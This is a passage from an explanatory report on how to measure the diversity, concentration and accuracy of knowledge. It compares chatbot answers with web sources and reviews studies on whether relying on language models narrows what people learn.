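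Hill-Shannon diversity (D) is poor at detecting the loss of a single rare claim. When 99% of the text on blight recommends copper and 1% recommends early planting, D is 1.06. If the advice to plant early disappears, D falls only to 1. D also does not distinguish true claims from false ones.

Sample size matters as well, because rare claims take longer to find. As Roswell (2021), in *How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?*, points out, two ecologists can count species along the same stretch of land and find opposite patterns just because one of them sampled more. The remedy is to estimate each sample's coverage, the share of the whole distribution that it has captured:

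coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n−1)f₁ / ((n−1)f₁ + 2f₂)

In this formula, n is the number of observations, f₁ is the number of claims seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If 100 observations include 20 claims seen once and 10 seen twice, coverage is about 0.80, so the next answer has roughly a one in five chance of containing a claim new to the sample. The researcher then cuts down the more complete samples until all have the same coverage. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) found that this gives more robust results than collecting the same amount from each place.

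*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models. The researchers put 200 differently worded requests to 27 models on each of 155 topics. A model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and another program grouped two claims together if each implied the other. In an automated check, about 14% of the ungrouped claims tested belonged in an existing group. Such errors make answers look more varied than they are, but they matter less for comparing models than for the absolute scores, because the same program grouped all the claims.

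A method that takes less work uses software to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researcher then averages the distances between all pairs. But texts on the same subject get similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. When they applied this method to their own data, most of the rise in diversity over time that they had found by counting claims disappeared, as did the differences between large and small models.

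### Measuring concentration

Diversity measures describe how many different things people come across. Concentration measures describe how unequally attention falls on them, and researchers mostly apply these to citations. The Gini coefficient averages the gap between every pair of works:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to paper i, n is the number of papers and x̄ is the average number of citations. G is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has them all. For five papers with 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 citations, G is 0.6.

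Suppose the next year's five papers receive 1, 1, 1, 3 and 6 citations. Two papers that would have had no citations now have one each, and G falls to 0.4. But a researcher who works from reference lists never sees the papers that nobody cited. For that researcher, the first year has three papers, with 1, 3 and 6 citations, and G is 0.33. The second year has all five papers and G is 0.4, so the wider spread of attention looks like growing concentration.

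The Gini coefficient also depends on the average number of citations per paper. If all papers were equally good and citations were distributed among them at random, G would be about 0.52 with an average of one citation and about 0.18 with an average of ten. Longer reference lists can therefore lower the coefficient without anyone's choices becoming fairer.

The share of citations that goes to the top 1% of papers is simpler to explain, but it misses changes further down. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found that this share stayed at about 10% between 1980 and 2020 when they counted citations over two years, while the top 10%'s share fell from 50% to 44%. The Herfindahl index, which is also common, sums the squares of papers' citation shares. It tends to fall as a field grows, because n equally cited papers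 have an index of 1/n. None of these measures shows whether the most cited papers deserve the attention.

### Testing the long tail

Since averages can hide the loss of rare knowledge, researchers can test for it directly by listing well-supported but seldom mentioned claims in advance, then measuring what share of them appear in a chatbot's answers or in what people know. The list has to exclude poorly supported claims, such as the full-moon theory, because otherwise a chatbot would score higher for repeating them.

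A claim's absence from a small sample is weak evidence that a chatbot never makes it. If a chatbot gives a claim once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing it in 200 answers is only 18%. A test can also miss rare knowledge because of the topics it covers. Wright and colleagues used only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, and they acknowledge that this leaves out niche subjects.

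For citations, a natural test is whether obscure papers gain or lose more than famous ones. In *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, McCabe and Snyder (2015) sorted articles into fifths by the citations they received in their first two years of data, then studied only the later years. If they had ranked and measured articles in the same year, some would have entered the top group because of a lucky year, which would bias the comparison.

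### Beliefs and shared mistakes

Accuracy is the share of factual questions that people answer correctly. If researchers also ask how sure people are, they can measure calibration. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims they call 80% likely are true. The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability the person gave and o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower is better. Suppose six of ten claims about blight are true. A farmer who gives each claim a probability of 60% scores 0.24. A farmer who gives each claim 90% scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time.

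These tests need an answer key, so they tend to cover settled, well-documented questions, on which chatbots do best. If people can consult a chatbot during the test, the result mostly reflects the chatbot's knowledge. A test a month later without the chatbot better measures what they know. Testing understanding requires different questions, which ask people to apply what they know to a new case, such as whether planting a fast-maturing variety would work instead of planting early.

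To see whether people make the same mistakes, a researcher can compare how often two people both get a question wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If two farmers each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 4 questions. If they are both wrong on 16, the correlation between their errors is (0.16 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.75.

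Even a small correlation between people's judgements makes a large group much less useful. If the typical correlation between two people's judgements is r, the average of n judgements varies as much as the average of n/(1 + (n−1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, the average judgement of the valley's 101 farmers varies as much as the average of about 9 independent judgements.

This measure can mislead because some questions are hard for everyone, and people who have never shared a source will still tend to get those wrong together. It therefore makes sense to compare the overlap among people who use the same chatbot with the overlap among people who use none, on the same questions. Simple agreement isn't a substitute, because two people who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of yes-or-no questions, however independently they think.

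### Sources and new contributions

To measure traceability, a researcher samples claims from a text, leaving out widely known facts, and checks whether the source given for each claim exists and whether it supports the claim. Suppose that of 100 claims, 70 come with a source, 63 of those sources exist, and 45 support the claim. Checking only for invented references would give a 90% success rate (63 of 70), though a reader could trace only 45 of the 100 claims.

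Counting sources can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. Ten web pages that all repeat Ana's bulletin provide evidence from only one field trial, and a model may have written some of them.

The usual measure of whether people are still producing knowledge is a count of new work over time, such as questions on a forum, edits to an encyclopedia or published field trials. These counts include a lot of repetition, so a fall can exaggerate the loss of new knowledge. Suppose a growers' forum receives 1,000 questions a month, 900 of which already have answers in the archive. After chatbots arrive, the total falls to 500. If 480 of the missing questions were repeats, the forum has lost only 20 of its 100 new ones. Counts can also hide a loss, because generated posts can keep the total steady while people leave. A better count would include only contributions that people wrote and that add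 something new to the archive, but somebody would have to read them.

### Individual and collective breadth

Suppose there are 100 claims about blight worth knowing, and 100 farmers each read 3 of them at random. The chance that every farmer misses a particular claim is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so together they know about 95 claims. If they instead learn from a chatbot that teaches them all the same 10 claims, each farmer knows more than three times as many, but together they know only 10.

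The decline is uneven. When half the farmers have switched, the group still knows about 80 claims, because the other 50 farmers together know most of the claims. When 90 have switched, it knows about 34. A researcher who studied the valley halfway through might conclude that the group would lose little knowledge from the change.

The figure of 95 makes the old arrangement look slightly better than it was, because only one farmer knows some of those claims. If we count only the claims that at least two farmers know, the random readers' total is about 80.

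This problem also arises with recommender systems, the software that suggests products or songs. A system that shows everyone the same varied list has high individual diversity but not high aggregate diversity (*Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation*, 2022). *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated shoppers who followed recommendations to different degrees. All but one of the recommenders tested led individuals to explore more while collective diversity fell, in one case by 28%. But *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found only small changes in collective concentration on data from the music service Last.fm, though it found large increases on data from Amazon. Simulation results also depend on how researchers assume shoppers behave.

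*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly found that help from a shared AI agent improved each person's creative work, but the work became less varied across people as more of them adopted the agent.

### Choosing a baseline

People don't choose which 3 claims to read at random. Suppose that before the chatbot, all 100 farmers typed "potato blight" into a search engine and read the top result, so they all knew the same 4 claims. A chatbot that teaches everyone the same 10 claims then increases both individual and collective breadth. The chatbot gives the same answers in both examples, and only the baseline differs.

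Wright and colleagues compared models with the first 40 Google results for each topic. They call this a weak baseline because they searched only for the topic's name, and a more thorough search would probably find more. The 40 results are a reasonable measure of what someone could find, but a much less reliable guide to what people took in before chatbots, because hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a subject. Models may also have written some of the pages, since Wright and colleagues ran their search on 1 January 2026.

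Another option is to compare a model with an earlier stage of itself. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models to name solutions to climate change before and after post-training. They gave each model 64 wordings of the question, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. Because the questions were identical, any difference came from the training. The method also shows which topics became less common, while a diversity score shows only that some did. Peter and colleagues note that some of this loss may be welcome, since post-training is also meant to make answers more accurate and less toxic. But the comparison doesn't include readers, so it can't show whether anyone learned less.

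Anything true that people learn from a language model is a gain if they would never have asked the question without it. Survey researchers rarely ask people what they would have done without the model, and people may not know.

### Showing that models caused the change

A **randomised trial** is the most direct method. Researchers give a chatbot to some people, chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so later differences are probably due to the chatbot. The groups are hard to keep apart, though, because anyone can open a chatbot on a phone or ask a friend who has one.

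Trials are also better at measuring individuals than groups. A trial with 1,000 farmers gives 1,000 measurements of accuracy but only two of collective breadth, one for each half of the farmers. To learn much about groups, researchers would have to randomise whole villages or schools. Even then, a trial lasting a few months would be too small to affect Wikipedia or a growers' forum, which might lose contributors only after millions of people have switched to language models.

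Two earlier trials illustrate the limits. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Matt and colleagues randomly assigned customers of an online music store to different recommenders. One recommender suggested hits and niche products equally often. It increased diversity among the items but did not affect the diversity of overall sales. McCabe and Snyder describe an experiment by Davis and colleagues, who randomly chose articles in physiology journals to be free to read on publication and found no difference in citations after a year. McCabe and Snyder doubt that this result applies more widely because the experiment covered few journals, scholars outside the field may not have heard about it, and the other articles became free after a year.

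When a trial is impossible, researchers can use a **staggered rollout**, in which a technology reaches some places before others, and analyse it with **difference-in-differences**. Say chatbots reach the north of the valley in 2024 and the south in 2026. A sample of northern farmers knew 60 distinct claims in 2023 and 50 in 2025, and a sample of southern farmers knew 62 and then 57. The estimated effect is

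(50 − 60) − (57 − 62) = −5

The north lost 10 claims, but the south lost 5 without chatbots, so the method attributes only 5 of the north's losses to chatbots. This assumes that, without chatbots, the north would have followed the same trend as the south. The assumption would fail if, say, chatbots came to the north first because its farmers were younger and already read less. Researchers can check whether the two halves followed the same trend in earlier years, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to.

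Southern farmers may also hear the chatbot's advice from northern relatives, which would make the effect look smaller. When the chatbot reaches many places on different dates, simple versions of the method also compare places that get it later with places that already have it. If the effect is still growing in the early places, the calculation subtracts that growth from the estimate.

McCabe and Snyder's study of journals shows how much a measured effect can depend on the comparison. An earlier study by Lawrence had found that computer science conference papers that were online received 336% more citations than printed ones from the same conferences, but people may have put their best papers online. McCabe and Snyder studied 100 economics and business journals that went online at different times. They compared each volume's citations before and after it went online, allowing for general trends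 and the volume's age. The overall effect was indistinguishable from zero, though one archive, JSTOR, raised citations by about 10%.

The same worry applies to studies that compare people who use AI with people who don't. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) compare the spread of topics in papers that use AI with the spread in other papers, and they say they can't fully identify cause and effect.

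**Comparison with trends from before 2022** is often the only option for a whole population, because ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once in November 2022. Suppose an index of forum activity fell by 2 points a year, from 100 in 2015 to 86 in 2022, and stands at 70 in 2026. Assuming the old trend would have continued without models, the index would have reached 78, so models can account for at most 8 of the 30 points lost.

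Trends often don't continue. Kozlowski and colleagues found that citations became less concentrated from 1990 until sometime between 2005 and 2010, then levelled off or became more concentrated again, depending on the method. Someone who extended the earlier trend into the following decade would have found an apparent effect of any technology introduced around that time. The pandemic and changes to search engines also overlap with the spread of chatbots, and a trend line can't separate their effects.

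### Did online journals narrow science?

Two careful groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about the effects of scholars' move from browsing printed journals to searching online in the 1990s and 2000s. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) linked citations from 1945 to 2005 with records of when journals went online, and compared each journal and subfield with itself as more of its back issues became available. The model predicted that with five more years of issues online, both free and through paid services, the number of distinct articles cited in an average journal would fall from 600 to 200. With ten more years available through paid services, it predicted that the Herfindahl index for a journal's citations, a measure of how concentrated they are, would rise from 0.088 to 0.105.

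Evans's explanation was that people leafing through print come across work they weren't looking for, while people who search and follow links quickly find out what everyone else thinks is important. Evans therefore considered poor indexing one of the chief values of library research in print.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, counted citations to more than 27 million papers and found that citations were becoming less concentrated in every broad area except the humanities. In medicine, the share of papers that together received 80% of citations rose from 24% in 1990 to 33% in 2005. More papers were also receiving at least one citation. The Herfindahl index fell as well, but this is the weakest of the three results because the index tends to fall as a field publishes more. They concluded that the narrowing Evans described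 was either marginal or an artefact, though they acknowledged that their data didn't include online availability.

The two studies addressed different questions. *Literature Citations in the Internet Era* (Gingras, Larivière and Archambault, 2009) repeated the criticism in *Science*, and Evans replied that the original report had acknowledged the long-term spread of citations. The report's claim was that journals drew narrower citations than they would have if they had stayed offline. Both findings could be true, because citations can spread over time and still be narrower than they would have been without online access.

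Counting methods explain another part of the disagreement. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient for 1980 to 2020 in four ways. They started from either the papers published each year or the reference lists of that year's papers, and either included or excluded uncited papers. When they included uncited papers, concentration fell by 5% to 8% from both starting points. When they used reference lists and excluded uncited papers, it rose by 4% to 7%, for the reason shown in the five-paper example. The share of papers that other researchers had not cited within ten years of publication dropped from 34% for papers published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010, so many papers that would once have gone uncited were entering the reference lists with few citations. Kozlowski and colleagues prefer the measures that include uncited papers because journals accepted those papers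 and they are part of the scholarly record.

The evidence for Evans's claim that online access narrowed citation is weak. McCabe and Snyder object that Evans assumed a single time trend for all journals. Online access arrived in later years and for issues of particular ages, so differences between journals' citation trends could easily look like effects of going online. In their own data, JSTOR increased citations to famous and obscure articles to a fairly similar degree, and online access raised the share of articles that received any citations. They studied only leading economics and business journals, so Evans could still be right about other fields.

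Even proof of the narrowing would not have shown that it was harmful. In the same exchange of letters, K. Brad Wray suggested that scientists might be spending less time on irrelevant papers. Christopher von Bartheld and colleagues pointed out that citation indexes don't record why an author cited something. Evans accepted that the study had counted references without identifying their purpose, but argued there was no evidence that online access gave researchers better judgement.

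### Which measure for which standard

Few of these measures are informative on their own, since a fall in diversity can be good if accuracy rises with it. The interpretations below assume a suitable baseline and the same counting method before and after the change.

| Measure | Standard it serves | Reading that suggests a better state | Reading that suggests a worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-Shannon diversity of claims | Breadth | Rises while accuracy holds steady or improves | Falls because well-supported claims have gone |
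| Number of claims that at least a few people in a group know | Collective breadth | Rises along with what each person knows | Falls even though each person knows more |
| Gini coefficient or top 1% share, with uncited works included | Breadth, and not agreeing too early | Falls faster than longer reference lists would explain | Rises while open questions remain unsettled |
| Share of rare, well-supported claims that turn up | Breadth in the long tail | Rises | Falls, even if average diversity is stable |
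| Accuracy and Brier score, without a chatbot at hand | Accuracy, including suitable confidence | More right answers and a lower Brier score | Fewer right answers, or more confident mistakes |
| Questions that apply knowledge to a new case | Human understanding | More people can work out the answer | People know the fact but can't use it |
| Correlation between people's errors | Independence | No higher among users of one chatbot than among non-users | Higher among users of one chatbot |
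| Share of claims with a real source that supports them | Traceability | Rises | Falls, or real sources no longer support the claims |
| New contributions that people write and the archive lacked | Keeping knowledge current | Steady or rising | Falls faster than the earlier trend |
| Any of these, calculated separately for each community | Fairness between communities | Gaps between communities shrink | One community bears most of the loss |

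## How do chatbot answers differ from the sources they replace?

The most detailed comparison between language models and the web comes from Wright and colleagues, who counted the distinct claims in each on the same topics. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Twenty-four were versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, and the other three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Thirty of the 155 topics were general, such as free speech and nuclear weapons. The other 125 were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Korean king Sejong the Great and the Eschede train disaster in Germany.

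### Claims from 27 models and from Google

The researchers started with 1,000 request templates, such as "write me an essay about" a given topic. They removed those unlikely to produce factual claims, like requests for songs, and picked 200 of the remaining 479 at random. Each model answered all 200 requests on every topic twice, once using only what it had learned in training and once with passages from Google's top 20 results.

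Llama 3.1 split the responses into claims, three sentences at a time, producing about 41 claims per response. The claims scored 4.69 out of 5 for faithfulness to the text in an automated check, though the splitting missed about one claim in every four passages. The grouping program compared each claim only with the six most similar ones.

An average model working from parametric memory had a Hill-Shannon diversity of about 940 per topic, and retrieval added about 657. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, while Google's top 40 results scored 3,110, or 18.7% higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the samples of model answers, which lowers the pages' score.

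Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, which came out a year earlier. Larger models scored lower. Compared with medium-sized models, those with up to 8 billion parameters scored about 219 points higher, and those with 27 billion or more scored about 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text and so give more predictable answers.

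### What the diversity scores leave out

Hill-Shannon diversity counts true and false claims alike, so a chatbot can raise its score by making things up. If Chloe asks ten times when the growers published their bulletin, a chatbot that answers "1987" every time has a diversity of 1, and one that invents a different year each time has a diversity of 10. Wright and colleagues accept that diversity needs to be read alongside accuracy, but they did not measure accuracy.

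This makes the result on size hard to interpret. Small models may offer a wider range of sound information, or they may just make more varied mistakes. The country scores raise the same doubt. Without retrieval, answers were about equally diverse for most countries but more diverse for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Models have probably seen less text about Ethiopia than about France, so if diversity reflected knowledge, answers about Ethiopia should not have been more diverse. Some of the extra claims may be made up. Google's results contain errors too, so the comparison with search could be off in either direction.

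The 40 web pages on a topic averaged 12,836 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or about 380,000 words in total, which would take one person roughly 25 hours to read. A few very long pages pull up that average. The median page had 2,132 tokens, almost the same as the 2,100-token limit for each model answer. For one person, the natural comparison is therefore between one answer and one or two pages, but the study doesn't include it.

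The University of Copenhagen press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) quotes Wright as saying that people are largely exposed to the same information "over and over again". That may be true, but the study it describes measured how varied the text was, and no readers took part. Search users who all read the top result also learn much the same things. People who ask a chatbot will probably word their requests differently and get somewhat different answers.

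The study is also becoming outdated, as its newest model dates from August 2025. It includes none of Anthropic's Claude models or Google's Gemini models, and it tested a retrieval system the researchers built themselves instead of the search features of commercial chatbots. The 18.7% gap is small next to the fivefold rise between two OpenAI models, so a newer model could have closed it. The finding that retrieval widens answers seems more durable, since it held across the models on average and retrieval plainly gives a model more to draw on.

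### Countries and languages

Retrieval widened answers most on general topics and on topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The researchers ran their Google searches from the United States. The effect was larger for topics where Google returned more varied pages, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 13 groups of topics. A chatbot with retrieval therefore passes on the unevenness in its search results.

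Wright and colleagues tested whether models' accounts of a country were closer to Wikipedia's articles in English or in the local language. They compared claims the models made from parametric memory with articles on the same topics in both languages. For five of the eight countries they could compare, the models' answers covered a significantly wider range of the claims in the English articles than in the local ones. Coverage of the local articles was not significantly wider for any country.

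Two features of the test probably widen this gap. The researchers wrote all their requests in English, so someone who asks about Brazil in Portuguese might get a more Brazilian answer. And if an English article is longer than the local one, it contains more claims that the models' answers can match.

Whether the tilt towards English does harm depends on what the user would otherwise have read. An English speaker who can't read Portuguese would have read about Brazil in English anyway, and so loses nothing. A Brazilian student who asks in English instead of reading Brazilian sources may lose a good deal. The tilt is also a missed opportunity for the English speaker, because a model with access to both the English and Portuguese articles could include what the Portuguese one adds.

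### Gaps that come in patches

Sahu and colleagues tested models on databases of facts with true-or-false questions. The models scored higher on entries with more links, but this relationship was much weaker in T-Rex, a database that covers only things that appear in Wikipedia. The researchers think this is because Wikipedia is so well represented in training text that even its minor entries are well covered. If so, links matter mainly as a sign of how much people have written about something.

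The same researchers found that models tend to do about equally well on neighbouring entries, meaning entries that share a fact. They call this knowledge homophily. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, measured it by giving each entry v a score K(v), the share of its facts that the model recognises, and then calculating

H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over all neighbours u

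If a model recognises half the facts about a village and scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 on three neighbouring entries, those scores differ from the village's 0.5 by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The average difference is 0.2, and H is one minus that average, or 0.8. Across the five databases, H also peaked at roughly 0.8. When the researchers replaced each entry's real neighbours with the same number of random entries, H was lower in every database. In one sample, the model knew a cluster of countries well and a cluster of historical football matches and players less well.

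Neighbours' scores are alike partly because neighbours share at least one fact, and the model's judgement of that fact counts towards both scores. If an entry has only one or two facts, this alone pulls its score towards its neighbour's. Random entries don't share facts like this. A more practical test suggests that the pattern is real but modest. The researchers wanted to find facts that two small models didn't recognise, so that they could train the models on them. When they chose facts at random, 54% were unrecognised. When they used a program that predicted each entry's score from its neighbours' scores, 61% were.

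Gaps in a chatbot's knowledge are worse for a reader when they cluster in related topics than when they are scattered at random. A reader who gets a poor answer about an obscure valley might try asking about the next valley, the local growers' association or the river that runs through both valleys. If the gaps were scattered, some of those questions would probably get good answers and lead her back to what she wanted. When the gaps are clustered, she is likely to get several poor answers in a row, and they may well sound as confident as the good ones.

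### Do different chatbots give the same answer?

She could also ask a different chatbot, but that helps only if its answers are different. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how alike models are on 100 requests with no single right answer, drawn from records of real conversations. One asked for a metaphor about time and another for a motto for a social media page about success. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of variation. The researchers then measured how similar the embeddings of each pair of answers were, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

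When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

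These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers would normally be. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.8 looks high by comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. From the original study's responses, they selected pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

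In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even under a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so the models do converge, but much less than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted the metaphors about time and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 responses from the original project, and found that 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. The rest used many rarer images, such as a thief. The second cluster was therefore mostly an illusion, but the models look hardly more varied without it. Newer models were slightly more varied, using the river in 80.5% of their responses. Time was one of the least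 varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so models are generally less narrow than this example suggests.

Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of all 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The count would be 1 if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 of the 25 if the models were interchangeable. The average was about 8, which suggests that the models' answers overlap but remain somewhat distinct.

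None of this shows that models' answers are less varied than people's. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and human writers might choose it just as often. To check, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the requests, but abandoned the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Researchers who want a human baseline may now have to use text from before 2022 or watch people write.

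Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues object to the conclusion that only changes to training can fix the lack of variety, but that conclusion appears in just one wording of *Artificial Hivemind*. In another, Jiang and colleagues call training one important part of the solution and say their comparison with unrelated answers only shows the scale.

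Chatbots that produce similar metaphors and mottos may not give similar factual answers. Two chatbots could both use a river metaphor and still disagree about potato blight. People who ask several chatbots in order to catch mistakes need to know whether the chatbots make the same mistakes, which neither study tested.

### What post-training promotes and removes

*Artificial Hivemind* suggests a possible reason why models' answers become less varied. During post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models. The scores matched the ratings noticeably less well when people rated the answers about equally good. If a reward model prefers one of several equally good answers, training will favour that answer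 and the others will become rarer.

"Generative monoculture" is the tendency of models' answers to vary much less than the text they learned from. As part of research on this tendency, Peter and colleagues compared climate answers from eight model families before and after post-training. After post-training, the answers mentioned renewable energy far more often, and social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often.

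For the largest models, the log-odds ratio for renewable energy was 3.8. Peter and colleagues describe this as making the topic about 45 times more likely to appear, but 45 is the factor by which the odds increase. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a small model mentions renewable energy in 20% of its answers before post-training, its odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of about 11, which is a probability of 92%. The topic would become between four and five times as common, which is still a large change.

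Some of the narrowing probably comes from models following instructions. A typical request asked for the best solution "in a sentence". Before post-training, one Gemma model answered with a long sentence that covered social justice, energy, transport and farming. Afterwards, it named renewable energy and carbon capture. The later answer is narrower but fits the request better. Answers might narrow less when the request is for a list of the main approaches.

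Peter and colleagues argue that post-training tilts answers towards technical fixes and away from social change. Their second test, on homelessness and poverty, supports this less clearly. After post-training, answers mentioned reform of pensions and of landlords' practices less often, but they mentioned universal basic income, a fairly radical social policy, much more often. The pattern also varies between models. Nuclear power became rarer in the eight families but much more common in the low-cost commercial models they tested from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Developers' choices, which outsiders can't see, probably determine which ideas remain in the answers.

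Asking a model to brainstorm before answering recovered a little of the lost variety. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically on climate questions, stayed closest to the range of topics that models covered before post-training. Peter and colleagues take this as support for using many specialised models instead of a few general ones, though the evidence comes from one specialised model and one subject.

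### How often the answers are wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) reports a study in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, checked chatbots' answers about the news. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answers separated opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions of its own.

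They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The assistants differed a great deal:

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

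EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), a press release, gives 45% as the rate of misrepresentation, but this includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or unhelpful source. Without Gemini, the rate would be about 34%. The 20% rate for accuracy problems is a better guide to how often someone would come away with a wrong fact or an altered quotation.

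The quality of answers also depended on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Chatbots did better on settled facts than on changing ones, which matters because people often turn to the news for facts that are still changing.

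The citations in a chatbot's answer may not lead readers to the source of its claims. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a Radio France comedy segment, altered a quotation from it and presented the joke as reporting. Its link for the segment led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The answer also cited a Wikipedia page without linking to it, and that page's own source was a paywalled article.

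Journalists in the study rated only the AI assistants' answers, so the figures can't show whether a reader would have done better with the first page of Google results, a tabloid or a well-informed friend. Broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences, which may have made their journalists stricter. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add and which gave the assistants another way to fail on sourcing.

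The best comparison is with an earlier round of the same research, which the BBC published in February 2025. By the BBC's ratings alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. Refusals to answer also fell, from 3% to 0.5%. The improvement suggests that the 2025 figures overstate today's error rates, but newer figures are scarce. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still relied on the October 2025 results.

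The broadcasters named the sources they wanted, so their study also can't show which outlets assistants choose on their own. For Hungary, the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) tests which sources ten AI systems show to people who ask about news, politics and public affairs. Studying this country by country makes sense because the results on retrieval suggest that the quality of the local web affects what a chatbot can offer.

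Bad citations do more damage when readers don't follow them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

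## Do people learn less, or learn different things, from a chatbot?

People forget or ignore much of what they read, so a chatbot can give a narrow or badly sourced answer without changing what anybody knows. Randomised trials can measure what people retain by comparing what they can do on their own after using a chatbot, a search engine, a textbook or nothing. Researchers usually report the difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.2 SD would move an average student to about the 58th percentile.

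### Summaries and links

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes one in which 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched the question with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote the advice. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, and wrote shorter, less original advice.

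The two groups might have come across different facts, so the next experiment held the facts constant. Each of 1,979 participants typed a single query and saw the same prepared results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who saw links still wrote richer advice. The pattern also held when everyone used Google and only some saw an AI Overview, so the format seems to matter as well as the content.

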